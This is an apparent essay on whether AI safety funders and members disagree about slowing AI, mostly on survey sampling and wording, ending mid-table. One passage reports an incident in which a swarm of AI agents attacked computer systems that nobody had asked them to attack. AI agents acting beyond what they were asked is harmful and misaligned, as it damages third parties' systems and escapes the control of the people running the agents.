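# When a movement's funders and its rank and file disagree about AI policy

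## The funders, the members and their disagreement over AI policy

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, charities, campaign groups and donors who think advanced artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm, including human extinction, and want to prevent it. A small number of very rich people supply most of its money, usually through foundations. Thousands of others do its research, staff its organisations, lobby in their spare time, or just think of themselves as part of it. In 2026, as the question of slowing AI down reached Congress and the White House, people in and around the movement argued openly about whether its funders and members want the same laws.

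Here, *funders* are the donors whose money the movement depends on and the foundations that direct that money for them. *Leaders* run the movement's organisations or set its agenda, whether or not they control money. The *rank and file*, or members, are people who work or volunteer for the movement, give it small sums or identify with it, but do not direct its money. The *opinion gap* is the difference between what funders or leaders want and what members want on the same question.

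### Who is in the movement

Much of the AI safety movement grew out of effective altruism (EA), whose followers use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) traces EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Many followers came to believe that AI might destroy humanity unless someone found a way to keep it obedient to human values, and many of them took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

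Effective altruism (EA) and AI safety overlap, but they are not the same movement. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, called it "false to say EA is AI safety" and pointed out that global health has for years received much more of the money. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, observes that AI safety now has its own recruitment and training programmes, and that many who come through them care about AI but have no particular interest in EA. A post on EA's own forum, *the soul of ea is in trouble*, describes former effective altruists who now call themselves only "people working on AI safety". *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* reports that some people have even begun to treat EA as a legacy movement, but favours having it take on a wider set of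 AI problems. A survey of effective altruists therefore covers a different, though overlapping, population from people working on AI safety, and the two groups are drifting apart.

The money in AI safety starts with donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, the field's largest foundation, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Foundation staff decide which applicants get the money, which gives them far more influence than their own wealth would. EA has no leader or spokesperson, eNCA reports, and Robinson's centre supports the movement without directing it. Employees of funded groups depend on the next grant for their salaries. Volunteers include the people who came to Washington in 2026, some from as far away as Idaho and Alaska, to lobby congressional offices with the campaign group PauseAI US. Sympathisers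 agree with the movement, read its work and sign its statements, but don't attend its events.

One person can belong to several of these layers. Holden Karnofsky used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, remains a leading advocate of EA, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. An AI company employee who donates shares to the movement also works in the industry it wants to restrain.

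The sociology paper *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, 1977) distinguishes a movement's potential beneficiaries, who would gain directly from its success, from its "conscience constituents", who supply resources but would not gain directly. White northerners who gave money to the American civil rights movement are the usual example of conscience constituents. The distinction fits EA's work on malaria well, because a donor in California is not at risk of catching the disease.

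The idea of a conscience constituent, a supporter who does not stand to benefit from a movement's success, fits AI safety less well. If the danger is human extinction, a billionaire benefits from preventing it as much as a volunteer does, so nobody is a conscience constituent in the strict sense. But the cost of the remedy differs. A halt to AI development could greatly reduce a fortune held in AI shares, while costing a volunteer very little. Whether that difference changes anyone's opinion is an empirical question.

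### The policies in dispute

"Slowing AI down" covers a range of proposals, and people who use the phrase often have different ones in mind. Five positions cover most of the public argument:

1. An immediate pause, meaning a halt to the development of more powerful AI systems, usually until developers meet stated safety conditions. PauseAI US lobbies for a global treaty to this effect. Senator Bernie Sanders, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports, wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Development would resume, slowly, only if the talks failed.
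2. A pause triggered by an event, such as a serious accident or a model that passes some threshold of dangerous ability. Governments would build the brakes now and use them later. Yonathan Arbel's *Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button* is a proposal for a legal power of this sort.
3. Binding regulation without a pause. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that requires testing of the most advanced models and lets the government block unsafe ones, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.
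4. Voluntary company commitments. The leading example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding", which is to say that no court will enforce it.
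5. No slowdown. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, has publicised the argument that a slower America just lets its adversaries catch up. Trump himself was quick to reject an international slowdown, as Forlini notes.

The five positions overlap. A regulator with the power to block an unsafe model can, in effect, pause one company. Someone can also favour binding law this year and a pause after the first disaster, so the positions do not form a single scale.

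People who agree on policy can still disagree over tactics. For example, two members might both want an international treaty, but one favours protesting outside the Capitol and talking bluntly about extinction, while the other would rather brief committee staff in private or fund research into how inspectors could verify that a data centre is complying. Members also disagree about research. PauseAI US stays away from the AI companies because it thinks the industry can too easily capture work done inside them, and it gives technical safety research only cautious support. Opponents inside the movement find that caution close to insane. They argue that a few worried people withdrawing from the field will not stop AI, so someone needs to learn how to make it safe.

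Olvera writes that narrow technical work makes up much of Coefficient Giving's AI grants. A foundation with that record might oppose a pause, or it might favour one but think that protests are a poor way to get it.

### Rival accounts of the gap

Pause campaigners tend to say that the funders are too close to the AI companies to oppose them. Many EA followers work at the companies, a former foundation head is married to Anthropic's president, and newly rich AI employees now donate to safety organisations, some of which evaluate the donors' own employers. On this account, the rank and file would go further than the funders allow. These ties establish a possible motive, but they do not show what a given funder wants, let alone what the members want.

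Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes a broader criticism, arguing that EA as a whole is too closely tied to the AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. He wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. This has a different implication from the campaigners' complaint. If the whole of EA leans towards the industry, members included, then funders and members may largely agree with each other, and the main disagreement is between the movement and people outside it.

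Olvera has the opposite sympathies. She describes the "doomers", who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 50%, as a loud minority, and says most people in AI safety do unglamorous work on computer chips, cybersecurity or export controls. She suspects that many doomers privately think the chance is lower and project certainty to spur people to act. If she is right, the visible disagreement is between loud members and quiet ones, and the funders' views could be close to the typical member's.

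Olvera's evidence is the people she knows. It has some value, since she has been around EA since 2017, but an organiser who spent a weekend with PauseAI volunteers could just as sincerely report the opposite. Even if she is right about how likely members think extinction is, that doesn't show what they want governments to do, which is what the dispute is about. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well want a pause, because 5% is an enormous risk to run with everybody's life, and someone who puts it at 60% may think a pause unworkable.

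The funders do not share a single view on AI policy, though both camps talk as if they did. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the movement's larger donors, backs restrictions on AI. If the members are moderate, he would be more radical than they are, which is the reverse of the gap that pause campaigners describe.

### What the company heads backed in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared in July with the signatures of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Their request weakened the assumption, fairly safe until 2026, that anyone close to the AI companies opposed slowing down.

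On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and that, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The heads of the rival laboratories responded within nine hours, and Berkowitz records their words. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

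It would be natural to conclude that the industry had come round to the pause campaigners. It had not. Amodei states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
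- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law now stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the levels of ambition he proposed for the international step. The easiest agreement would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He also said that the democracies, if acting alone, should slow down no further than their lead over China allows. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

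The other three committed to less. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators and welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation. Musk and Hassabis, in those messages, endorsed an account of the problem and a general direction for addressing it.

Amodei (2026) made his position clear at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit that keeps recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and would pace the frontier as a whole. States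 could pass stricter laws in most areas, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees strongly with the points on state laws and lawsuits, but considers even the best safety practice that Anthropic holds up to its rivals "woefully inadequate". Amodei's proposals place him at the demanding end of the camp that supports binding regulation without a pause. He also signed the voluntary accord, which he called only "a start".

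Critics doubted the motives as well as the plan. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the first essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and suggested that refusing would show they were seeking regulation that suits them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but asks why the company that is winning it should set the pace. Lifland disagrees with the plan itself, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China could allow, so an international deal is probably unavoidable.

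Now that the company heads have changed their position, asking whether AI development should slow down is no longer a good way to measure the opinion gap. Amodei and a PauseAI volunteer both answer yes, though they disagree about nearly everything that would follow. Closeness to the industry also no longer predicts opposition to every kind of slowdown. If the campaigners are right about the funders, the gap should appear when people are asked about binding regulation and a pause separately, with most funders supporting only regulation and most members supporting a pause.

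To test whether a movement's funders and members disagree about AI policy, a researcher has to decide who counts as a member and how to sample them fairly. The survey questions have to distinguish one kind of slowdown from another, and people whose salaries depend on the funders need a way to answer candidly. The researcher must also decide whether to weight each person equally or by the money they control, which can greatly change the result. Few funders and leaders will fill in a questionnaire, so the researcher needs another way to find out what they want. If the groups do differ, it then makes sense to ask why, how the difference affects the movement's strategy, and how much say members should have over money that is not theirs.

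## Deciding who counts as the community and drawing a sample

Whether most of the rank and file support a policy can depend on who counts as rank and file. Suppose 2,000 people work at AI safety organisations and 40% of them favour an immediate pause. Another 500 people volunteer for pause campaigns, and all of them favour one. Including the volunteers raises support from 40% to 52%, which turns a minority into a majority.

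### Five definitions of a member

The loosest approach counts anyone who says they belong to EA or the AI safety movement. This suits the question of whether someone who claims to speak for "effective altruists" represents the people who use that name. It works less well for AI safety, because some people have dropped the EA label but still do the same work. It also includes people whose only connection to EA is a book they read and liked.

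A researcher can use a stricter definition and count only highly engaged people, such as those who give the movement several hours a week. They know the arguments and would have to carry out whatever strategy the funders chose, so their views matter most if the question is whether the movement's committed core supports that strategy. But the most engaged people are often paid by a funder, so a stricter definition also raises the share of grantees in the sample.

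People employed in the field are the right population for testing the pause campaigners' suspicion that funded organisations promote milder policies than their own staff believe in. Safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to place. They work on AI safety in any ordinary sense, but a pause would halt their employers' main business. If a survey pools them with charity staff, the combined figure will not describe either group.

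Small donors are the people to ask if the question is who might replace a large funder that left, and on what terms. Some of them are easy to find, because Giving What We Can knows who has taken its pledge. But many pledgers give to malaria charities and may have no settled view on AI policy.

Researchers can ask campaign volunteers what compromise the movement's activists would accept, or how many of them would go to Washington again next year. But volunteers' answers can't show whether members in general favour a pause. PauseAI US recruits people who favour one, so its volunteers would be nearly unanimous whatever other members thought.

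All five definitions leave out people who have already quit. If pause supporters left EA because its funders would not back them, a survey of those who stayed would find funders and members in agreement.

The researcher should therefore fix the definition before seeing any answers and never use a policy opinion as a test of membership. Better still, the researcher should ask every respondent about all five kinds of involvement and publish the results for each group separately. Readers can then find the figure they care about, whether they think volunteers are the real movement or not part of it.

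### Why there is no list to draw from

The standard way to survey a group is to pick names at random from a list of its members. Statisticians call the list, or any other means of reaching the members, a sampling frame. A trade union can use its membership roll. The AI safety movement has no roll, no dues and no agreed test for joining, so nobody can draw a random sample of it directly or say how many people it contains.

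Public health researchers faced this problem long ago when studying drug users and sex workers. Heckathorn (1997), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, calls a population hidden when it has no sampling frame and publicly admitting membership could be threatening. AI safety plainly has no sampling frame, but admitting membership could be threatening only for some people in it, such as an AI company employee who privately wants the government to stop the company. Salganik and Heckathorn (2004), in *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling*, list "participants in some social movements" as a hidden population, alongside illegal immigrants and draft resisters.

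Phoning people at random and asking whether they belong is impractical for a small movement. Salganik and Heckathorn calculate that finding 500 members of a group that makes up 1% of a city would take about 50,000 screening interviews. A movement of 10,000 people is a much smaller share of the population. Even if all of them were American voters, finding 500 by phoning voters at random would take more than ten million interviews.

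What remains is a choice among imperfect substitutes.

### Staff lists, event lists and open links

A census of staff is the cleanest of these methods. The researcher lists every organisation in the field and surveys all of their employees. The result is accurate if the list is complete and if the staff who ignore the survey think like those who answer it. The list usually leaves out organisations that large foundations don't fund, because the easiest organisations to find are those in a large foundation's grants database. Foundations are more likely to fund people who share their outlook, so a census built from such a database could make the opinion gap look smaller than it is.

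Random samples from event or mailing lists reach further. Conference organisers might supply attendees' addresses, and newsletter publishers might supply subscribers' addresses. Every name on a list has a known chance of selection, and the researcher can follow up with people who don't reply. Someone who appears on three lists has roughly three chances of selection, so the researcher has to merge the lists and remove duplicates first, or give that person's answer less weight. Where organisers keep no list, a researcher can choose meetings at random and interview the people who come, a method known as time-space sampling. Either way, the results describe people who attend events or subscribe to newsletters. They leave out sympathisers who have never been to an event and volunteers who consider the conferences a waste of money.

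Such gaps in a list can be large. Salganik and Heckathorn compared two surveys of jazz musicians, one that drew its names from the musicians' union and one that found musicians through their friends. In San Francisco, 81.6% of the union sample had had their work played on the radio, against an estimated 31.4% of all the city's jazz musicians. The greater success of union members was perhaps predictable, but it would have been hard to guess that the union list contained too many women in San Francisco (21.9% against an estimated 11.1%) and too few in New York (16.1% against 23.7%). Similarly, a researcher who knows that conference-goers are unusual still can't assume that they are more likely, or less likely, to support a pause.

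The cheapest method is to post an open link to a questionnaire on forums, in newsletters and in group chats, so that anyone can fill it in. The 2024 EA Survey relied on such links. They reach people who aren't on any list and can bring in thousands of responses within weeks. But the researcher has to assume that people who complete the survey hold the same opinions as people who don't, which is hard to believe when the subject is an active dispute and one side has a campaign organisation that can circulate the link.

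Researchers with a bad sampling frame can stay honest by claiming less. They need a sample of the movement to claim that "members of the AI safety movement favour a pause", but only the attendance list to claim that "people who attended this conference in 2026 favour a pause". The narrower claim may be interesting enough.

### Recruiting through friends

Respondent-driven sampling, which Heckathorn introduced, recruits people through friendships within the movement, so it doesn't need a membership list. The researcher starts with a few members, called seeds. Each seed fills in the survey, says how many other members they know, and receives a few coupons (online, personal links) to pass to some of them. Those people do the same, usually for a small payment, and recruitment continues until the sample is large enough.

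People with many friends are more likely to receive a coupon, so the raw sample contains too many of them. Salganik and Heckathorn correct for this by estimating the network before the population. They start from the premise that friendships go both ways, so if supporters of a pause have 6,000 friendships with non-supporters, non-supporters have the same 6,000 with supporters.

Suppose, for example, the survey finds that supporters of a pause know 20 members each on average, and that 30% of those friendships are with non-supporters. Non-supporters know 40 members each, and 20% of those friendships are with supporters. That gives 20 × 0.3 = 6 friendships between the camps for every supporter and 40 × 0.2 = 8 for every non-supporter. Both figures count the same friendships, so the totals must match. There must therefore be 8 supporters for every 6 non-supporters, which means 57% of the movement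 favours a pause. The raw sample would have settled at only 40% in favour, because the coupons went disproportionately to well-connected non-supporters.

Salganik and Heckathorn also prove that the choice of seeds stops mattering as the chains grow. This answers the oldest objection to recruiting through friends, that any bias in the first few people would spread through the whole sample.

But the proof depends on conditions listed in *Assessing Bias in Population Size Estimates Among Hidden Populations*. Friendships must be mutual, and the network must be connected, so that a chain starting anywhere could reach anyone. Respondents must accurately report how many members they know and pass their coupons to a random selection of them. The proof also assumes that the same person could take part twice, which no real survey allows. *Linked Ego Networks* (2012) finds that when the sample is less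 than a tenth of the population, the estimates hold up well despite low response rates and misreported friend counts.

Of the conditions that respondent-driven sampling depends on, random recruitment seems the least likely to hold in the AI safety community. A volunteer who receives three links to a survey about pausing AI will probably send them to the friends who care most about the issue. *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling* notes that it is unclear how often online studies meet the conditions, because many don't report enough to check.

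Even when the method works as intended, it is imprecise. Friends resemble each other, so each new respondent adds less information than a stranger would. *Linked Ego Networks* cites simulations by Goel and Salganik in which the variance was typically five to ten times that of a simple random sample. With that much variance, 500 respondents give about as much precision as 50 to 100 people chosen at random.

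The usual formulas understate this imprecision because they assume that whom a person might recruit depends only on that person's own group, and not on who recruited them. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013) tested this assumption on 215 real networks from schools and universities, and it failed in every one. It would surely fail here too. A pause supporter recruited by another campaigner probably belongs to a campaign group full of supporters, while one recruited by a chip-policy analyst probably works among people who disagree.

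Respondent-driven sampling is therefore a reasonable way to reach volunteers and sympathisers who aren't on any list, but it doesn't measure a gap of a few points well.

### How much a biased response costs

People who use open links often defend them by citing the number of replies. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) quantifies how much that number can help.

Take a community of N people. For each person, let G be 1 if they favour a pause and 0 if they don't, and let R be 1 if they respond to the survey and 0 if they don't. The fraction who respond, f, is then the average of R over the whole community. The product R × G is 1 only for supporters who respond, so the level of support among respondents is the average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the true level of support, which is the average of G, gives the survey's error:

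error = (average of RG) / f − (average of G)

error = [(average of RG) − (average of R) × (average of G)] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G. A covariance is always the correlation between two quantities, ρ, multiplied by both their standard deviations. Write σ for the standard deviation of G. Since R is only ever 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Therefore:

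error = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f = **ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ**

This follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any survey, random or not, provided respondents answer truthfully. The three factors are the correlation between responding and holding the opinion, a term that shrinks as more of the community responds, and the spread of opinion. In a random sample, the correlation averages zero and its typical size is about 1/√N, because chance alone decides who responds. With an open survey link, the correlation can take any value.

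In a hypothetical community of 10,000 people who split evenly on a pause, σ is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.05, which most researchers would call negligible, and 1,850 people respond, then f is 0.185 and the error is 0.05 × 2.1 × 0.5, or about 5 points. The survey would show about 55% in favour when the true figure is 50%.

Another way to express this error is the effective sample size, which is the size of a random sample that would typically be just as inaccurate. A random sample of m people has an average squared error of about σ²/m. Setting that equal to the square of Meng's error gives m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²), or about 91 for the 1,850 respondents.

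| People who respond | Share of the community | Error when ρ = 0.05 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.39% | 40 points | 1.6 |
| 500 | 5% | 11 points | 21 |
| 1,850 | 18.5% | 5 points | 91 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 2.5 points | 400 |

In the survey of 1,850, a correlation of 0.05 means that about 20.4% of supporters respond, compared with about 16.6% of opponents. A gap this small can arise without any manipulation if supporters are slightly more willing to respond. But a researcher who treated the respondents as a random sample would report 55% support with a margin of error of 2.3 points, and would wrongly rule out an even split. More replies with the same bias would shrink the margin of error and make the researcher more confident in the wrong estimate, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

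The 40-point error for a poll of 39 depends on much more lopsided participation, because the same correlation describes more extreme behaviour when hardly anyone responds. For the poll to be that wrong, about 35 of the 39 would have to be supporters, which means supporters were roughly nine times as likely to vote as opponents. Meng shows that when 39 people respond from an evenly split community of 10,000, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.063, so 0.05 is close to the worst case. If supporters were only slightly keener than opponents, as in the survey of 1,850, self-selection would again shift the result by about 5 points, and chance would add a margin of error of 16 points.

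A small movement does have one advantage over a country, since a pollster can hope to reach a large share of it. For a given correlation, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population, which Meng calls the Law of Large Populations. Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, where a large survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With some 230 million eligible voters, that correlation would have made 2.3 million responses about as accurate as a random sample of 400. In the community of 10,000, the same correlation would shift the result of the survey of 1,850 by half a point.

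Reducing the correlation still helps a lot. If reminders to reluctant people cut it from 0.05 to 0.04, the 1,850 responses would be as useful as 142 random ones instead of 91. With the correlation still at 0.05, the same improvement would take about 770 more responses.

Nobody can calculate the correlation between responding and opinion from the survey alone, because everyone in the data responded. Researchers need an outside record to compare it with. Election pollsters have the vote count, but there is no such record of what AI safety people think about a pause. The best a researcher can do is include a question whose true answer is on file, such as whether the respondent attended a certain conference, and check how far the survey's result is from the record. Even if the survey is accurate about attendance, it may still be wrong about policy views.

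### What happened with the vaccine surveys

The American vaccination campaign of 2021 gave statisticians a rare chance to check large surveys against a real count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the first doses that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recorded among adults. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse about 75,000 per round, and an Axios-Ipsos panel about 1,000.

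By mid-May, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau's survey overestimated it by 14. The Axios-Ipsos panel was off by 4.2 points, and the CDC's figure had fallen within its stated margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey received 250,000 responses a week, but in April its effective sample size was less than 10.

The smallest survey did best largely because of how it found people. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of home addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to people who lacked them. The Census Bureau also started from addresses, but could contact only the 81% of households for which it had an email address or mobile number. Facebook invited its active users. Even after weighting, the share of people without a college degree in the Facebook sample was nearly 20 points too low, and this group was less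 likely to have had the vaccine. Bradley and colleagues found that education and race could not account for all the error, so something else about the people who answered must have mattered too.

This doesn't seem to be peculiar to one country. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared a survey with a median of 25,000 responses to one with 2,700. The larger survey was off by 37 points on average and the smaller by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 German surveys and found a median error of 9.8 points. In 29 of them, the error was too large to be due to chance, and 24 of those 29 overestimated vaccination.

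*Big data, big problems* (2021), a defence from the Facebook survey's side, concedes the overestimate but objects to judging a survey by one number. A survey that is always too high by the same amount can still show when opinion is rising. This is a fair point, and it applies to any yearly survey of effective altruists. If the same sort of people answer every time, the trend may be sound even when the level is wrong. But the bias has to stay constant, and in the American case it grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so part of the increase that the Facebook survey recorded never happened.

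A movement should spend its survey budget on reaching a modest number of randomly chosen people. A random sample of 400 names from merged staff, event and newsletter lists would have a margin of error of about 5 points if nearly everyone replied. Some people won't reply, and some members are on no list, so the real uncertainty is larger. I would still expect this sample to give a more accurate picture than an open link with several times as many responses, unless the lists were very poor.

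### A forum poll with 39 votes

In August 2025, a member of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, ran a poll to find out where effective altruists stood on speeding up or slowing down AI. Voters placed themselves on a scale of 21 positions, from subsidising superhuman AI everywhere to never building human-level AI at all. The poll drew 39 votes:

| Position | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
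| Never build human-level AI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause now, in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause if a certain event or threshold occurs | 21% | 8 |
| Other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Accelerate AI in a safer US laboratory | 5% | 2 |

The median voter wanted a pause triggered by some event. Of the 39 voters, 15 (38%) wanted to pause immediately or never build the technology, and only two wanted to speed anything up.

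The 39 voters were not a random sample. They were people who read the forum, opened a post about accelerating AI and cared enough to vote. In a community of 10,000, a correlation of about 0.013 between voting and wanting a pause would move the result by 10 points, only slightly more than the 0.01 that a random draw typically produces. Even if the sample had been random, support for pausing now or never building would lie somewhere between about 23% and 54%, so the poll could not show whether a majority held that view.

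The poll's author warned that the voters were a tiny subset of effective altruists and that the bias could be large. The poll shows only that at least 15 forum users were willing to back a pause or a permanent ban, and that few voters supported acceleration. This is some evidence against the idea that effective altruists generally want AI to go faster, but it isn't enough to estimate what share of them disagree with the funders.

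### A letter with more than 1,200 signatures

The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 outnumbered the forum voters by more than thirty to one. A saved copy of the signatory list from 28 July shows 1,134 of them: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and the rest from elsewhere. Of these, 267 withheld their names. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

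A petition measures opinion less well than a poll because people can't sign against it. The list of signatures would contain only supporters whether 5% or 95% of their colleagues agreed with the request. The people who didn't sign include opponents, people who never saw the petition, people who were afraid to sign and people who meant to sign but never did.

Converting a signature count into a share requires a denominator, and the choice of denominator matters a great deal. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), which covered an earlier letter, put the staff of Google's parent company at nearly 200,000 and OpenAI's at under 10,000, so about one in a thousand of the parent company's employees signed, and at least 3.3% of OpenAI's. But most of the 200,000 have nothing to do with building advanced AI, and Google's share would be much higher if only those who do were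 counted. Even with the right denominator, the share who signed is only a minimum for support, so if 3.3% of a company's staff signed, anywhere from 3.3% to 100% of the staff could support the letter.

Comparing the companies is also risky. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Employees take little risk by signing a letter their boss has endorsed, and might even hope to please. Anthropic's large total may owe as much to these incentives as to what its staff believe.

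Still, a bare count of signatures disproves any claim that nobody inside the companies wants the means to slow down. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so support extended to senior leadership. Researchers can also compare the number of people who signed in the first week with the number who sign later letters that make stronger demands.

The signature count can't show that the signatories want the same thing, because people with different views each add one signature. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that some of them attached. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panic. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the letter's site that "to survive, we must coordinate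 to slow down the race." *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) includes an interview with Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause." The people he talked to aren't a random sample either, but his account fits the letter's text, which asks only for tools.

The US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) nonetheless cited the "more than 1,300 employees" in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* while calling for mandatory rules on AI, which the signatories had not requested.

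Most of the signatories may not belong to the AI safety movement, so the letter could not measure the movement's opinion even if every employee had signed or refused. To learn what the companies' staff think, the organisers could have sent the same request to 200 randomly chosen employees at each company, with a box for "no". If nearly all of them replied, the result for each company would have been accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

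## Wording the questions and getting candid answers

Suppose three members of the AI safety movement say in a survey that they support a pause. One wants the leading American companies to voluntarily stop development for six months. Another wants a law passed now that would halt development after the first serious AI accident. The third wants a treaty that stops development in every country until scientists can prove the technology safe. The survey would count all three as supporters, though each might vote against what the other two want.

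A usable question about an AI pause has to specify who must stop, what triggers the pause, what ends it, whether it goes ahead if China refuses to join, and what people would give up for it. If the question omits these details, respondents will fill them in, and supporters will probably imagine a short pause that works while opponents imagine a long one that doesn't.

Even people who have thought little about AI may care who stops the research. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked Americans about a pause on some AI research and about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Democrats supported the agency more than Republicans did, but support for the pause did not differ by party. One explanation they suggest is that respondents pictured researchers pausing voluntarily, without government involvement.

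### What pollsters asked the public

The first polls on a pause followed an open letter in March 2023, in which more than 1,000 technology leaders asked researchers to stop developing certain large AI systems for at least six months. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) described the letter to 20,810 American adults, including its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". 69% were in favour and 13% were against.

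The question gave only one side of the argument, so YouGov ran an experiment a few days later on 1,000 adult citizens, randomly assigning each to one of three wordings. Support for a pause was 57% when the question didn't mention the letter, 61% with the original wording, and 60% when the question also quoted the letter's critics. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But only about 330 people saw each version, so chance could easily produce a seven-point difference between two of them. The experiment rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

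Support under the original wording also fell in the second poll, from 69% to 61% in about a week, more than chance would explain. The pause question had followed one about AI overtaking human intelligence in the first poll, but in the second it came after questions about nine ways humanity might end. The surrounding questions may have mattered more than the wording, or perhaps the letter was no longer fresh in people's minds.

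Elsey and Moss polled 2,444 adults later that April for Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and funders and posts its results on the EA Forum. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, gave the opposing view of other leaders, and let people answer that they were neutral. They found that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Elsey and Moss attributed the lower support to their more balanced wording. The neutral option probably explains only part of the difference, because even among people who took a side, 67% favoured a pause, compared with 72% to 76% in YouGov's experiment and 84% in its first poll.

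Later pollsters asked about longer pauses and more powerful systems. The survey company Verasight sponsored its own poll, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, also published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the polling firm Bryson Gillette. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents a poll that the AI Policy Institute, a research group focused on AI regulation, ran for itself. Data for Progress, a left-leaning pollster, asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the result and named no outside client for the poll.

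| Poll | Dates and sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
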